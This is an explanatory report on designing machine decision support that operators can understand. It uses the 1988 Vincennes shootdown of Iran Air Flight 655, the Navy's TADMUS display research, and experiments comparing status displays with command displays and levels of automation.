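# Machine-generated decision support that people can understand and act on

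## What decision support is, and a case where it was not understood

Decision support is any machine output meant to inform a person's decision, such as a radar picture, an alarm, a ranked list of targets or a written plan. A decision support system is the software that turns data into such output. The operator is whoever works the system and either acts on what it displays or passes it to a commander. Air-defence crews, pilots, doctors and emergency services all use these systems. Even accurate data are useless if the person deciding cannot find them, read them or relate them to one another in time.

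Much of the military research on this problem goes back to two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the captain of USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire. The aircraft attacked, and members of his crew died. The following year the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an approaching airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) write in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that the two events prompted a US Navy research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

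The second incident took place on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles, and records its own data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could therefore compare the system's second-by-second data with what the crew remembered. The inquiry's report is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which includes comments by the senior officers who reviewed it.

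### From take-off to launch

The Vincennes was already in combat when the airliner took off. Its crew had opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 06:43 Greenwich time. One of the ship's two guns then jammed, and the crew turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew directed the fighting. The airliner had left from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. American commanders had also warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

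The ship's radar picked up Flight 655 at 06:47, at a range of 47 nautical miles. An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". Like everything else the sensors followed, Aegis treated it as a track, meaning one object with a number and a set of data that the system updates over time. Its number was first 4474 and soon changed to 4131.

The crew's main clue to the aircraft's identity was its transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both send Mode III codes, but only military aircraft send Mode II. Throughout the flight, Aegis recorded only one code for the track, Mode III 6760. But at about 06:50, the identification supervisor read Mode II 1100 on a separate indicator at his console. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

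Fogarty's team worked out how this probably happened. The indicator received replies from one patch of sky, which did not move with the aircraft being tracked. The operator selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the indicator was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather. Another crewman, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only Mode III, but the F-14 report was not corrected.

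From then on the recorded data and the crew's beliefs moved apart.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew reported, or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Commercial schedules are to hand; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Supervisor announces Mode II 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Ship reports a closing F-14 to the task force commander |
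| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 | Two operators recall the altitude starting to fall at 20 to 25 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Air warfare officer hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Missiles leave the ship; operators recall altitudes between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |

One officer did notice the track climbing slowly at 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. Rogers had his own screen on the gunboats and relied on his air warfare officer for the air picture. He held off at 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would fire, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. In the last half-minute before the firing order, Rogers heard that it was descending and speeding up towards him. He had about three minutes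 and 40 seconds between first learning of the track and making his decision.

### What Aegis displayed, and to whom

The captain and his senior officers sat before four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track as a symbol with a line for its velocity, and could also display its identity, range, course and speed, but not its altitude. To see the altitude, an officer had to select the track and look at a small read-out on his own console, where altitude was one of eleven entries, between speed and the notes on identity.

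The altitude entry was a number with no indication of whether it was rising or falling. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) quotes an earlier description that says operators had to "compare data taken at different times and make the calculation in their heads". An operator who read 9,200 feet at 22 miles had to remember that figure, read 11,230 feet later and subtract, during a gun battle and with other tracks to watch. The crew also stated the aircraft's altitude in their radio warnings to it, as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000. Anyone who had compared those four numbers would have known that it was climbing.

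Two other features of the large screens made the mistake look better founded than it was. Flight 655's airway was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of the air warfare officer showed it as a single line. The airliner was about three miles from the centre of the airway, well inside it, yet Rogers counted its distance from the centreline as a sign of hostile intent. At 06:50 an operator had also attached the tag "F-14" to the airliner's symbol, so an officer who looked up for confirmation after that would have seen a colleague's guess in the same place as the radar's measurements.

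No one has settled why several people then believed the aircraft was descending. In his report, Fogarty drew on Navy medical advisers and favoured stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the tactical information coordinator had already decided the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously misread the data to fit. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, is sceptical, since five people at five consoles described the aircraft as descending. According to Rogers's memoir, the medical team itself had called a shared distortion of that kind "highly implausible". Roberts also describes how the stress explanation became accepted after psychologists who had read the report testified to Congress that stress had contributed, and Congress then paid for research on stress.

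The investigators raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had called out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes, or that he mixed up the two himself. This is easy to imagine because the recorded data put the aircraft at about 12,000 feet when its range was 12 miles, so "eleven, ten, nine" would have sounded like a descent. The coordinator remembered the launch as happening at 10,000 feet and 10 miles.

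In a 1992 thesis that Roberts summarises, Kristen Dotterway argued for a third explanation, that the airliner's first track number, 4474, had passed to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending, and that the crew were reading that aircraft's data. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the Navy's history office, presents this as fact, writing that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. The published text of the 1988 investigation contains no such exchange, and Fogarty's team concluded that no crossover of tracks had occurred on the data link between ships. Their timeline gives the theory some support. At 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor later remembered for the airliner. But it also puts that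 aircraft at 11,900 feet and shows the system dropping the track forty seconds later, apparently before the last and loudest reports of descent. The theory is possible, but Cox states it more confidently than the record allows.

Whichever account is right, the officers could have checked the spoken reports against the shared screen if it had shown an arrow for "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol. The arrow would have helped least if the captain was asking about the aircraft using a track number that had since been reassigned to another one.

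The senior officers disagreed about whether it would have changed the decision. Fogarty thought that a captain who had relied on the system's data alone might not have fired. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and he blamed the air warfare officer for not glancing at the read-out in front of him. That officer told the inquiry that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the errors mattered much. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would still have been an assumed enemy, closing and silent, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. This is a good argument against any claim that the display alone caused the deaths, but it is weaker as a defence of the display,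 because altitude was one of the few available indicators that could have counted in the aircraft's favour.

### Levels of decision, awareness and misplaced trust

Rogers's decision was tactical, meaning that it concerned a single engagement. Tactical decisions typically allow minutes. Operational decisions, such as which targets to strike and where to send units, shape a campaign from a headquarters and take hours to days. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, much of the current military interest in artificial intelligence is at this level, where commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly. Maven Smart System, an American targeting system, is the best-known example. Strategic decisions set national policy, including on war and the use of nuclear weapons. They may allow months, or only minutes if a leader is facing a report of incoming missiles.

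Errors pass between the levels. The task force commander who agreed to the engagement had no live data link to the ship and could not check the report that the aircraft was an F-14. After the launch, the ship's written report gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and falling. In his first public account in Washington, Crowe said it was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared Crowe's account with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted it on each point.

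Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where, against whom and on whose authority a force may use its weapons. The rules in effect for the Vincennes made it the captain's primary responsibility to defend his ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack.

To apply such orders, an officer needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For Flight 655, that meant perceiving that the track was at 11,230 feet and had been lower a minute earlier, understanding that it was an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, and projecting that it would level off at 14,000 feet and pass by. Understanding and projection depend on perception, but perception alone is not enough. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more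 of a potential threat, but anything in between is hard to classify. Flight 655 entered that middle band at about 20 miles, just when the decision was due. About a dozen variables bear on identity and intent, and two or three of them are seldom enough to decide the matter. Readings from a single moment also give an incomplete picture, so an officer needs the rate and direction of change to help judge the threat and look ahead. Even with a better display, projection is limited. CSET points out that accurate models are lacking for predictions about people, unlike predictions from physical laws. A computer can extend a line of climb, but it has no comparable basis for predicting what a silent pilot intends.

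People can also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is following machine advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes as an example of aversion. In its account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output.

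The investigation does not support this. Aegis did not identify the aircraft. Crowe wrote that it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew labelled the track, first as "unknown-assumed enemy" and then as "F-14". The system had recorded a Mode III code and a steady climb. Both fitted an airliner, but neither ruled out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III codes and sometimes followed civil air routes. The crew overlooked or misread data, but they did not reject advice, because the system gave none.

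Automation bias fits parts of the story better, though only loosely. The identification supervisor assumed that a reply on his indicator came from the aircraft he had selected. Commander David Carlson, aboard the frigate USS Sides about 18 nautical miles away, had a less advanced radar and concluded that the contact was no threat. According to Cox, Carlson thought it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had better information.

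After the inquiry, Crowe asked for a way to separate crucial information from the rest and for the vital items to go on the large screen, so that the captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the devices that show critical data on approaching targets. There is a strong case for a simpler picture, because nobody with a minute to decide can work through eleven entries for each of several tracks. But a simpler picture of what the crew believed at 06:53 would have shown "F-14, hostile, closing", which is quick to read but wrong. To catch the mistake, an officer needed details that a designer might well remove for simplicity: that a colleague had typed the label, that it rested on a momentary transponder reply, that the indicator had still been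 receiving signals from over the airfield, and that the track's number had changed. The picture has to be simple enough to use in the time available and complete enough to reveal an error, and each detail added to reveal errors makes it harder to use in time.

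## Turning sensor data into a picture that can be read in seconds

After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy paid psychologists and engineers to design a better display. Their programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), produced a prototype for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's sensors and weapons for him. The prototype used data the combat system already held, without new sensors, and changed where, when and in what form the two officers saw them. The team published each stage of the work, from a study of officers' decision-making to a test with experienced crews, so readers can see why each part of the display exists and judge how well the whole display performed.

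### Recognising a pattern or building a story

When time is short, experienced people rarely use the textbook method of making decisions, which is to list every option, weight the qualities that matter, rate every option on each quality, and pick the option with the highest total. Designers of earlier decision aids assumed that people decide by comparing options. Hutchins and colleagues accept that the textbook method may suit a beginner with an unfamiliar problem.

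TADMUS started from a different account, psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced person compares the features of a situation with situations he remembers. A good match brings back sensible goals, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and an action that worked before. If the case is familiar, he takes that action. If he is less sure, he first imagines carrying it out and looks for problems. When he finds one, he changes the action, or drops it and considers the next most typical response, without ever comparing the options side by side.

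Matching works badly when facts are missing or contradict each other. People then build a story that explains the facts. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors do this with trial evidence. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a ship and not answering its radio warnings. The pilot may be attacking, may only want to harass the crew, or may have no radio that can receive the warnings. Each story calls for a different response.

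To find out how often naval officers use feature matching and story-building, George Kaempf and two colleagues analysed 183 decisions from 14 real incidents aboard Aegis cruisers. Of these, 103 were about what was going on and 80 were about what to do. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers used feature matching in 87% of the exchanges in which they assessed a situation and story-building in 12%. Officers made 94% of their action choices by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement. Hutchins and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same analysis and add that officers compared several options in 5% of the action choices, or about four of the 80.

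Officers meant only 20 of those 80 choices to end the incident. They made another 24 to put the ship in a better position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to get more information. A display built only around the choice to shoot or hold fire would therefore have left out most of their decisions. The TADMUS team concluded that a display should mainly help officers understand the situation, because an officer who knows what he is facing usually knows what to do.

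The percentages describe how officers decide but don't measure how well. The Vincennes crew misidentified an aircraft that matched the pattern of an attacking F-14 because it came from an airfield shared by civilian and military planes, didn't answer radio calls and kept approaching. A display that speeds up pattern matching will also speed up errors like this. The figures also count every decision equally, although the few that required officers to build a story to explain the data were the ones with conflicting data, where a crew is most likely to mistake an airliner for a fighter. The team therefore had reason to support both matching and story building, even though officers used matching about seven times as often.

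### What experienced officers forgot

The designers also needed to know where officers went wrong with their existing displays. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, ran ten pilot sessions in a laboratory with six consoles that imitated an Aegis combat information centre. They set the scenarios in the Persian Gulf, where a ship may have 120 to 180 ordinary merchant ships and aircraft around it at once. Most of the threatening aircraft in the scenarios eventually flew away, as they usually do in reality, so the outcomes didn't show whether a team had made the right decisions. The researchers instead scored how the teams worked, and identified 148 errors from an expert observer's notes. The most common error was losing track of the overall tactical picture (33 cases), followed by failing to act on a message from another team member (21). In one scenario,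 a crew repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one, including when giving orders about it.

In the next, stricter experiment, six pairs of commanding and tactical action officers each worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest in each. Navy personnel working for the researchers played the rest of the crew, because weak support teams had hurt the performance of good officers in the pilot sessions. Hutchins and colleagues counted only errors that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, and found a mean of 14, with a range of 9 to 22. The officers carried out about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. In one case they engaged a Mirage fighter without first identifying it, and in another they engaged one without first warning it.

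Morrison and colleagues list the memory failures behind many such errors. Officers forgot track numbers or mixed up similar ones, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or one moving away as approaching. They linked events or their own ship's actions to the wrong track. Some also kept their first judgement of a threat regardless of what later data showed, or judged a track by old intelligence and by what other aircraft had done.

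This bears on the unresolved question of why the Vincennes crew thought Flight 655 was diving. Officers in a laboratory made the same mistake about altitude with no lives at stake. An ordinary lapse of memory is therefore enough to explain how one person could make the mistake, but not how five people made it together.

The lapse is easy to understand, because officers using the older consoles had to work out from remembered figures whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, as the Vincennes crew had to. According to Hutchins and colleagues, an officer may cycle through three or four aircraft in a minute. He must also remember which ones the ship has already warned and how each responded.

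### From each error to a part of the display

The designers gave each kind of error its own remedy on the screen.

| Difficulty | Display element | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a climb as a descent | Altitude trend arrow | An arrow for rising, level or falling beside the altitude figure |
| Forgetting what an aircraft has done | Track profile | The aircraft's past path, drawn as altitude against distance from the ship |
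| Having to recall or ask for missile ranges | Weapon envelopes | The zones that the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own weapons can reach |
| Overlooking one track while busy with another | Priority list | The most urgent tracks in order, with their main data and latest alerts |
| Holding on to a first impression | Basis for assessment | Evidence for a judgement, evidence against it, and the assumptions it needs |

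A further panel, the response manager, dealt with forgotten actions by laying out what the ship's orders called for and when.

More than any other feature, the track profile let officers see what they would otherwise have had to calculate. When an officer selected an aircraft, the panel replayed its path as a line. If the line rose as it neared the ship, the aircraft was climbing, and the officer could see this without remembering earlier altitudes. The same drawing showed the weapon envelopes, so he could also see whether the aircraft was close enough to fire at him and whether he could fire at it. On the older consoles, he would have had to recall each missile's range or ask a colleague, then compare it with the aircraft's distance.

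The "basis for assessment" panel was for cases in which an officer needed a story to explain the data. He chose a hypothesis, such as "threat" or "non-threat", and the panel sorted the available data into support, counter-evidence and assumptions. To treat a track as a threat, he might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down, he might think of sending a friendly aircraft to look. However, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the panel worked from a fixed set of possible conclusions, and that each item of data pointed to one of them. It could not help an officer reach an explanation that its designers had left out.

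Several of these features came from officers' objections to earlier versions. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed draft panels to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers, who had 18 years of service on average. The draft profile plotted altitude against time, but officers asked for altitude against range because their manuals draw attack profiles that way and they think about weapons in terms of distance. The draft evidence panel listed only the facts that supported each hypothesis. Its designers had expected a contrary fact either to rule the hypothesis out or to appear as support for another one. The version that Morrison and colleagues describe in 1996 also has a place for evidence against a hypothesis.

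The officers cared most about being able to check the machine. They wanted full lists of evidence and thought a system whose workings they could not verify was dangerous. In 1993, Hutchins and Kowalski had planned to filter out the background traffic and display only tracks that might matter. Because of the officers' concerns, the team had decided by 1996 that the prototype should not filter the data at all, and an officer could call up the raw data for any contact.

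### Eight teams in a simulator

Eight teams of experienced officers tested the prototype. Each team played four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype beside them, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either arrangement. All the scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which a large number of contacts, many of them ambiguous, appeared within a short time.

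At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks concerned it most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenario (p below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty). Late in the scenario, teams did about equally well with and without the prototype, probably because by then the dangerous tracks were obvious on any display. The prototype helped these officers spot threats earlier, when they had more ways to respond.

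Experts also scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement. With the prototype, teams were more likely to take defensive measures in time against an imminent threat, again with p below 0.05. They were no more likely to illuminate an aircraft (point a fire-control radar at it), and they issued no more warnings. Morrison and colleagues suggest that a commander with a good picture may hold back from such provocative steps, and they had predicted that better-informed teams would take them later. But the unchanged number of warnings is equally consistent with a display that made officers calmer and one that had no effect on warnings.

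The teams also talked less, exchanging fewer reports of sensor data because the two officers could now read much of it for themselves. The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the tactical situation, but the detailed results show no overall change in clarifying messages, which made up about a fifth of all communications. With the prototype, a smaller share of these messages concerned speed and altitude, electronic signals, or the identity and relative position of tracks. Questions about ambiguous orders became slightly more common, though not significantly. The researchers noticed that officers who used the prototype referred to tracks more precisely, which prompted colleagues to ask when an order was vague. Such questions would have been useful on a ship where two aircraft had shared a track number.

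Officers liked the prototype and rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to it in 66% of checks. Officers made less use of one panel, the comparison to norms, which used coloured squares to show how well a track's speed, altitude and other data fitted a known type of threat. The panel was based on a sound theory of how people think and was meant to support feature matching, the method officers use most, but they disliked it and did not use it as intended, and the designers dropped it.

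These results are encouraging, but they support only a modest claim. The study was small, with eight teams, and used a simulator of medium realism. The statistical tests on communications treat 16 pairs of observations as independent, although each team supplied two of them. Each team kept its old displays throughout, so the study measured the effect of adding a screen, not of replacing the old ones. It may also have understated the prototype's benefit, because officers had years of practice with their usual systems and only a short training session with the new one.

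The researchers lacked the resources to test the panels one at a time, so it is unclear whether the trend arrow, the track profile or the priority list produced the gains, and some panels may have contributed nothing. Unlike the version described at length in the same paper, the one they tested lacked the built-in map and still had the coloured squares. The reported measures do not cover whether a team would have shot down the right aircraft.

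A larger experiment was under way three years later. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight six-person teams on standard consoles with eight that had both the prototype display and a course in decision-making and teamwork. This design could show whether the combination worked, but it was less suited to measuring the effect of the display alone. However, five other teams had tried the display without the course in a pilot.

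### What each simplification can hide

The prototype simplified sensor data by combining it, plotting changes over time, ranking tracks, and hiding details until an officer asked for them. Each of these methods saves effort but removes something an officer may need.

When a display combines several measurements, it can hide how reliable each one was. The comparison to norms turned eight kinds of data into squares that meant "fits", "does not fit" or "unknown". Some of the officers who saw Rummel's drafts worried that one bad reading, or a vague boundary between types, would lead them to rule out the correct answer. The weapon envelope also hides uncertainty, though less obviously, because the system must assume what the aircraft is carrying in order to draw it. The prototype assumed the worst case. One officer told Rummel that a track's weapon range is usually unknown. Such a display aboard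 the Vincennes could have drawn a fighter's missile zone around an airliner, and the zone would have looked as certain as the radar data.

Showing change over time is the best supported of these methods, because the error it prevents occurred both at sea and in the laboratory. The trend arrow, however, has only three positions, so a gentle descent towards an airport and a steep dive look the same. The profile shows more, but the version officers preferred has no time axis, so a fast aircraft and a slow one on the same path produce the same line. Both elements also depend on the officer selecting the right track. If the officer selects the wrong one, the display shows the wrong aircraft's movement just as clearly.

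Ranking tracks requires a rule for what matters most, and the officers did not agree on one. One wanted to keep the existing Aegis order, which ranks tracks by the last opportunity to engage them. Two others wanted to combine that with the track's identity and the time until it could fire. Another thought a machine could not rank tracks usefully and wanted to pick them by hand. One complained that earlier lists had always been out of date. A rule that gives weight to identity will also rank a track too high if it is wrongly labeled hostile. After the experiment, officers asked for a longer list and the ability to override the machine's ranking. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* reviews later Navy studies that examined how officers judge threats and used the results to build a model and guidelines for displays.

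The prototype may have made it easier for officers to lose sight of the wider situation, because most of its panels described a single selected track in great detail. Several officers feared this, and three of the eleven who commented on the complete screen said they would hardly use it. One commanding officer preferred the map and said that "people that look at alphanumerics are dangerous to their own guys". The ranked list did protect against this danger, and another officer said he would check it from time to time to make sure he was not focusing on the wrong track. The revised version added a map of every track and put the most urgent ones in a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen, which stayed visible and changed order as priorities changed. The team was still testing that version when it published, so the results do not include the effect of these changes.

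Hiding details to simplify a display worked well when the details were still very easy to reach. An officer who moved the cursor over one of the coloured squares could read, for example, that a radar signal came from a set used on a particular fighter and which missile that fighter carried, without interrupting the electronic warfare operator. But the officers in Rummel's study disliked clicking buttons, and some said their existing consoles required too much of it. They also saw a serious problem in a draft alerts list where newer alerts could supersede older ones, and Rummel concluded that earlier alerts must stay easy to reach.

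The harder problem is that an officer has to suspect something before he looks for it. In the experiment with eight teams, both officers spent most of their time on the upper half of the screen, which held the track profile and the other panels for quick decisions, while the evidence panel was further down. Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997), in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, recorded where officers looked and found that seven of them glanced at the prototype about 5.5 times a minute, or once every eleven seconds. That is enough to read an arrow, but it leaves little time to weigh a list of evidence.

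The same researchers then showed officers still screens and asked specific questions about them. They had analysed only one officer's data when they published, so the result is only suggestive. He was asked five times what priority he would give a track, and he looked at the evidence panel once. When he was asked why his assessment might be wrong, also five times, he looked at that panel every time, but he also searched almost everything else on the screen, including panels the experts had not expected him to need. The researchers concluded that the design might not support this kind of critical thinking as well as it could, and proposed gathering the relevant information in a few panels that an officer could read with quick glances.

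## Showing the situation or recommending the action

Most panels of the TADMUS prototype showed officers what was happening and left them to decide how to respond. Human-factors researchers call this a status display. A command display shows the action to take, without the reasons for it. For a pilot flying through freezing cloud, a status display might show that ice has formed on the tail, while a command display might show how to set the flaps and engines. The command spares the pilot from working out what ice on the tail means for the controls, but makes wrong advice harder to notice.

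Hutchins and colleagues favoured status displays. They cited Andre and Wickens, who found that people with a status aid understood the state of a system more accurately. Andre and Wickens attributed this to commands making people think backwards, from the response to the situation that would justify it. A captain who sees "engage" on a screen still wants reasons before he gives the order, so he has to reconstruct the assessment that the machine has already used. A command therefore saves the most time for people who follow it without checking.

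In practice the two kinds of display overlap. The prototype's summary of each track included the system's label for it, "threat" or "non-threat". This label describes the situation, so it counts as status. But if a ship's orders call for a set response to threats, the label nearly determines the action.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation more finely, by the stage of human thinking that the machine takes over.

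| Stage | What the machine does | Example with an unknown aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Picks out the tracks that need attention |
| Information analysis | Combines data into an assessment | Marks a track as climbing, or as a probable airliner |
| Decision and action selection | Proposes or chooses an action | Recommends a radio warning |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | Transmits the warning |

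Status displays automate the first two stages, and command displays add the third.

At each stage the machine can do more or less of the work. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists ten levels of automation, most of them about choosing and acting. At the lowest level, the machine gives no help. Further up, it offers every option, then a few, then only one. At higher levels it acts once the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes it in time, and at the highest it acts alone.

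The stages are largely independent. A hospital could have software diagnose a patient and a doctor choose the treatment, or the reverse. This makes it hard to say how automated a whole system is. Other things being equal, a machine that works at a later stage or a higher level is more automated. But there is no common scale for comparing a machine that does all of the analysis with one that does little analysis but suggests an action.

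### What people do when the machine is wrong

Crocoll and Coury ran an early comparison in 1990 with an aircraft identification task. Some participants saw the machine's assessment of what an aircraft was, and others saw its recommendation of what to do about it. Both kinds of help improved performance by about the same amount when the machine was right, but participants given recommendations did worse than those given assessments when it was wrong.

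Pilots showed a similar pattern in a flight simulator. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, split 27 pilots equally among a status display, a command display and no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on. Pilots with accurate information from either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid. Pilots with inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, particularly when they used command displays or met unfamiliar icing.

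Wrong advice about icing can be worse than none because wing and tail stalls require opposite responses. A pilot should lower the nose if the wing stalls but pull back if the tail stalls. A pilot with no aid can at least go by how the aircraft feels. If a status display wrongly reports ice on the tail, the pilot still has to work out the response and may notice while doing so that the report does not fit. A command to pull back removes that step. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, though, and it does not show that status displays are safe. Wrong status information can also do harm, as the "F-14" tag did aboard the Vincennes.

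In a third experiment, closer to the work of a headquarters, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 people to match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command and control task. One aid organised the relevant information. Three others recommended engagements, ranging from a list of candidates to a single best choice. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. At 80% reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy more with all three recommending aids than with the information aid. At 60%, accuracy fell with both kinds. In another simulated battlefield task, with sessions of up to 30 minutes, wrong recommendations again harmed people's choice of targets more than wrong information did.

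Across the experiments, a wrong recommendation usually does more harm than a wrong picture of the situation. It is less clear whether a correct recommendation helps more than a correct picture, since Crocoll and Coury found little difference in accuracy. Rovira and colleagues' results also suggest that the extra harm depends on how much people have come to rely on the aid. Someone who has seen it fail in four cases out of ten has reason to check its output. If it fails in only two out of ten, they may check less, so making an aid more reliable can make each remaining error more harmful.

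### How reliable a recommendation has to be

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is a demanding standard, and we can use some arithmetic to work out when it applies.

Suppose the same sensors and analysis feed both displays, so that both are right or wrong together. Compared with the status display, the command display raises the share of correct decisions by G percentage points when the machine is right and lowers it by L percentage points when the machine is wrong. The two displays do equally well on average when the machine's reliability is L / (L + G). The command display does better above that figure and worse below it.

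The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Correct decisions | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a status display | 85% | 70% |
| With a command display | 95% | 40% |

Here G is 10 points and L is 30, so the break-even reliability is 30/40, or 75%. If the machine is right 80% of the time, people decide correctly 84% of the time with commands and 82% with the picture. If it is right 70% of the time, the figures are 78.5% and 80.5%. Commands can therefore be worth having even when the machine is wrong 20% of the time. But if G is zero, as Crocoll and Coury's results suggest it sometimes is, the break-even point is 100%. Sarter and Schroeder's rule then holds exactly, and only a saving in time or effort could justify the command.

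The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the errors people make after wrong advice are three times as serious as their other errors, L counts as 90 instead of 30, and the break-even point rises to 90%. An air-defence officer might reasonably use a much higher multiple for shooting down an airliner, although failing to stop a real attack can also kill many people.

An average can also hide a group of cases in which the machine does badly. Suppose it is right 95% of the time in familiar cases, which make up two thirds of the total, and 50% of the time in the rest. It is still right 80% of the time overall, which is above the break-even point of 75%. In the unfamiliar third, however, people would decide correctly 67.5% of the time with commands and 77.5% with the picture. Giving commands only in familiar cases could solve this, and the FAA recommends that an aid alert the user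 when a problem is beyond its capability. The machine would have to recognise such a problem, though, and when it is wrong because it lacks a fact, it may have no sign that anything is missing.

### What 18 experiments show together

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how automated they were and by how well people performed, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that more automation went with better performance.

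| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls. They found no middle level of automation that brought the benefits without the risks.

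The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The result is barely significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The method was also coarse because it used only the order of the conditions and treated every non-significant difference as a tie.

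The most important finding for choosing a display concerns the step from analysis to action selection. Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps when they have to take over. They recommended keeping the operator at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be a serious concern.

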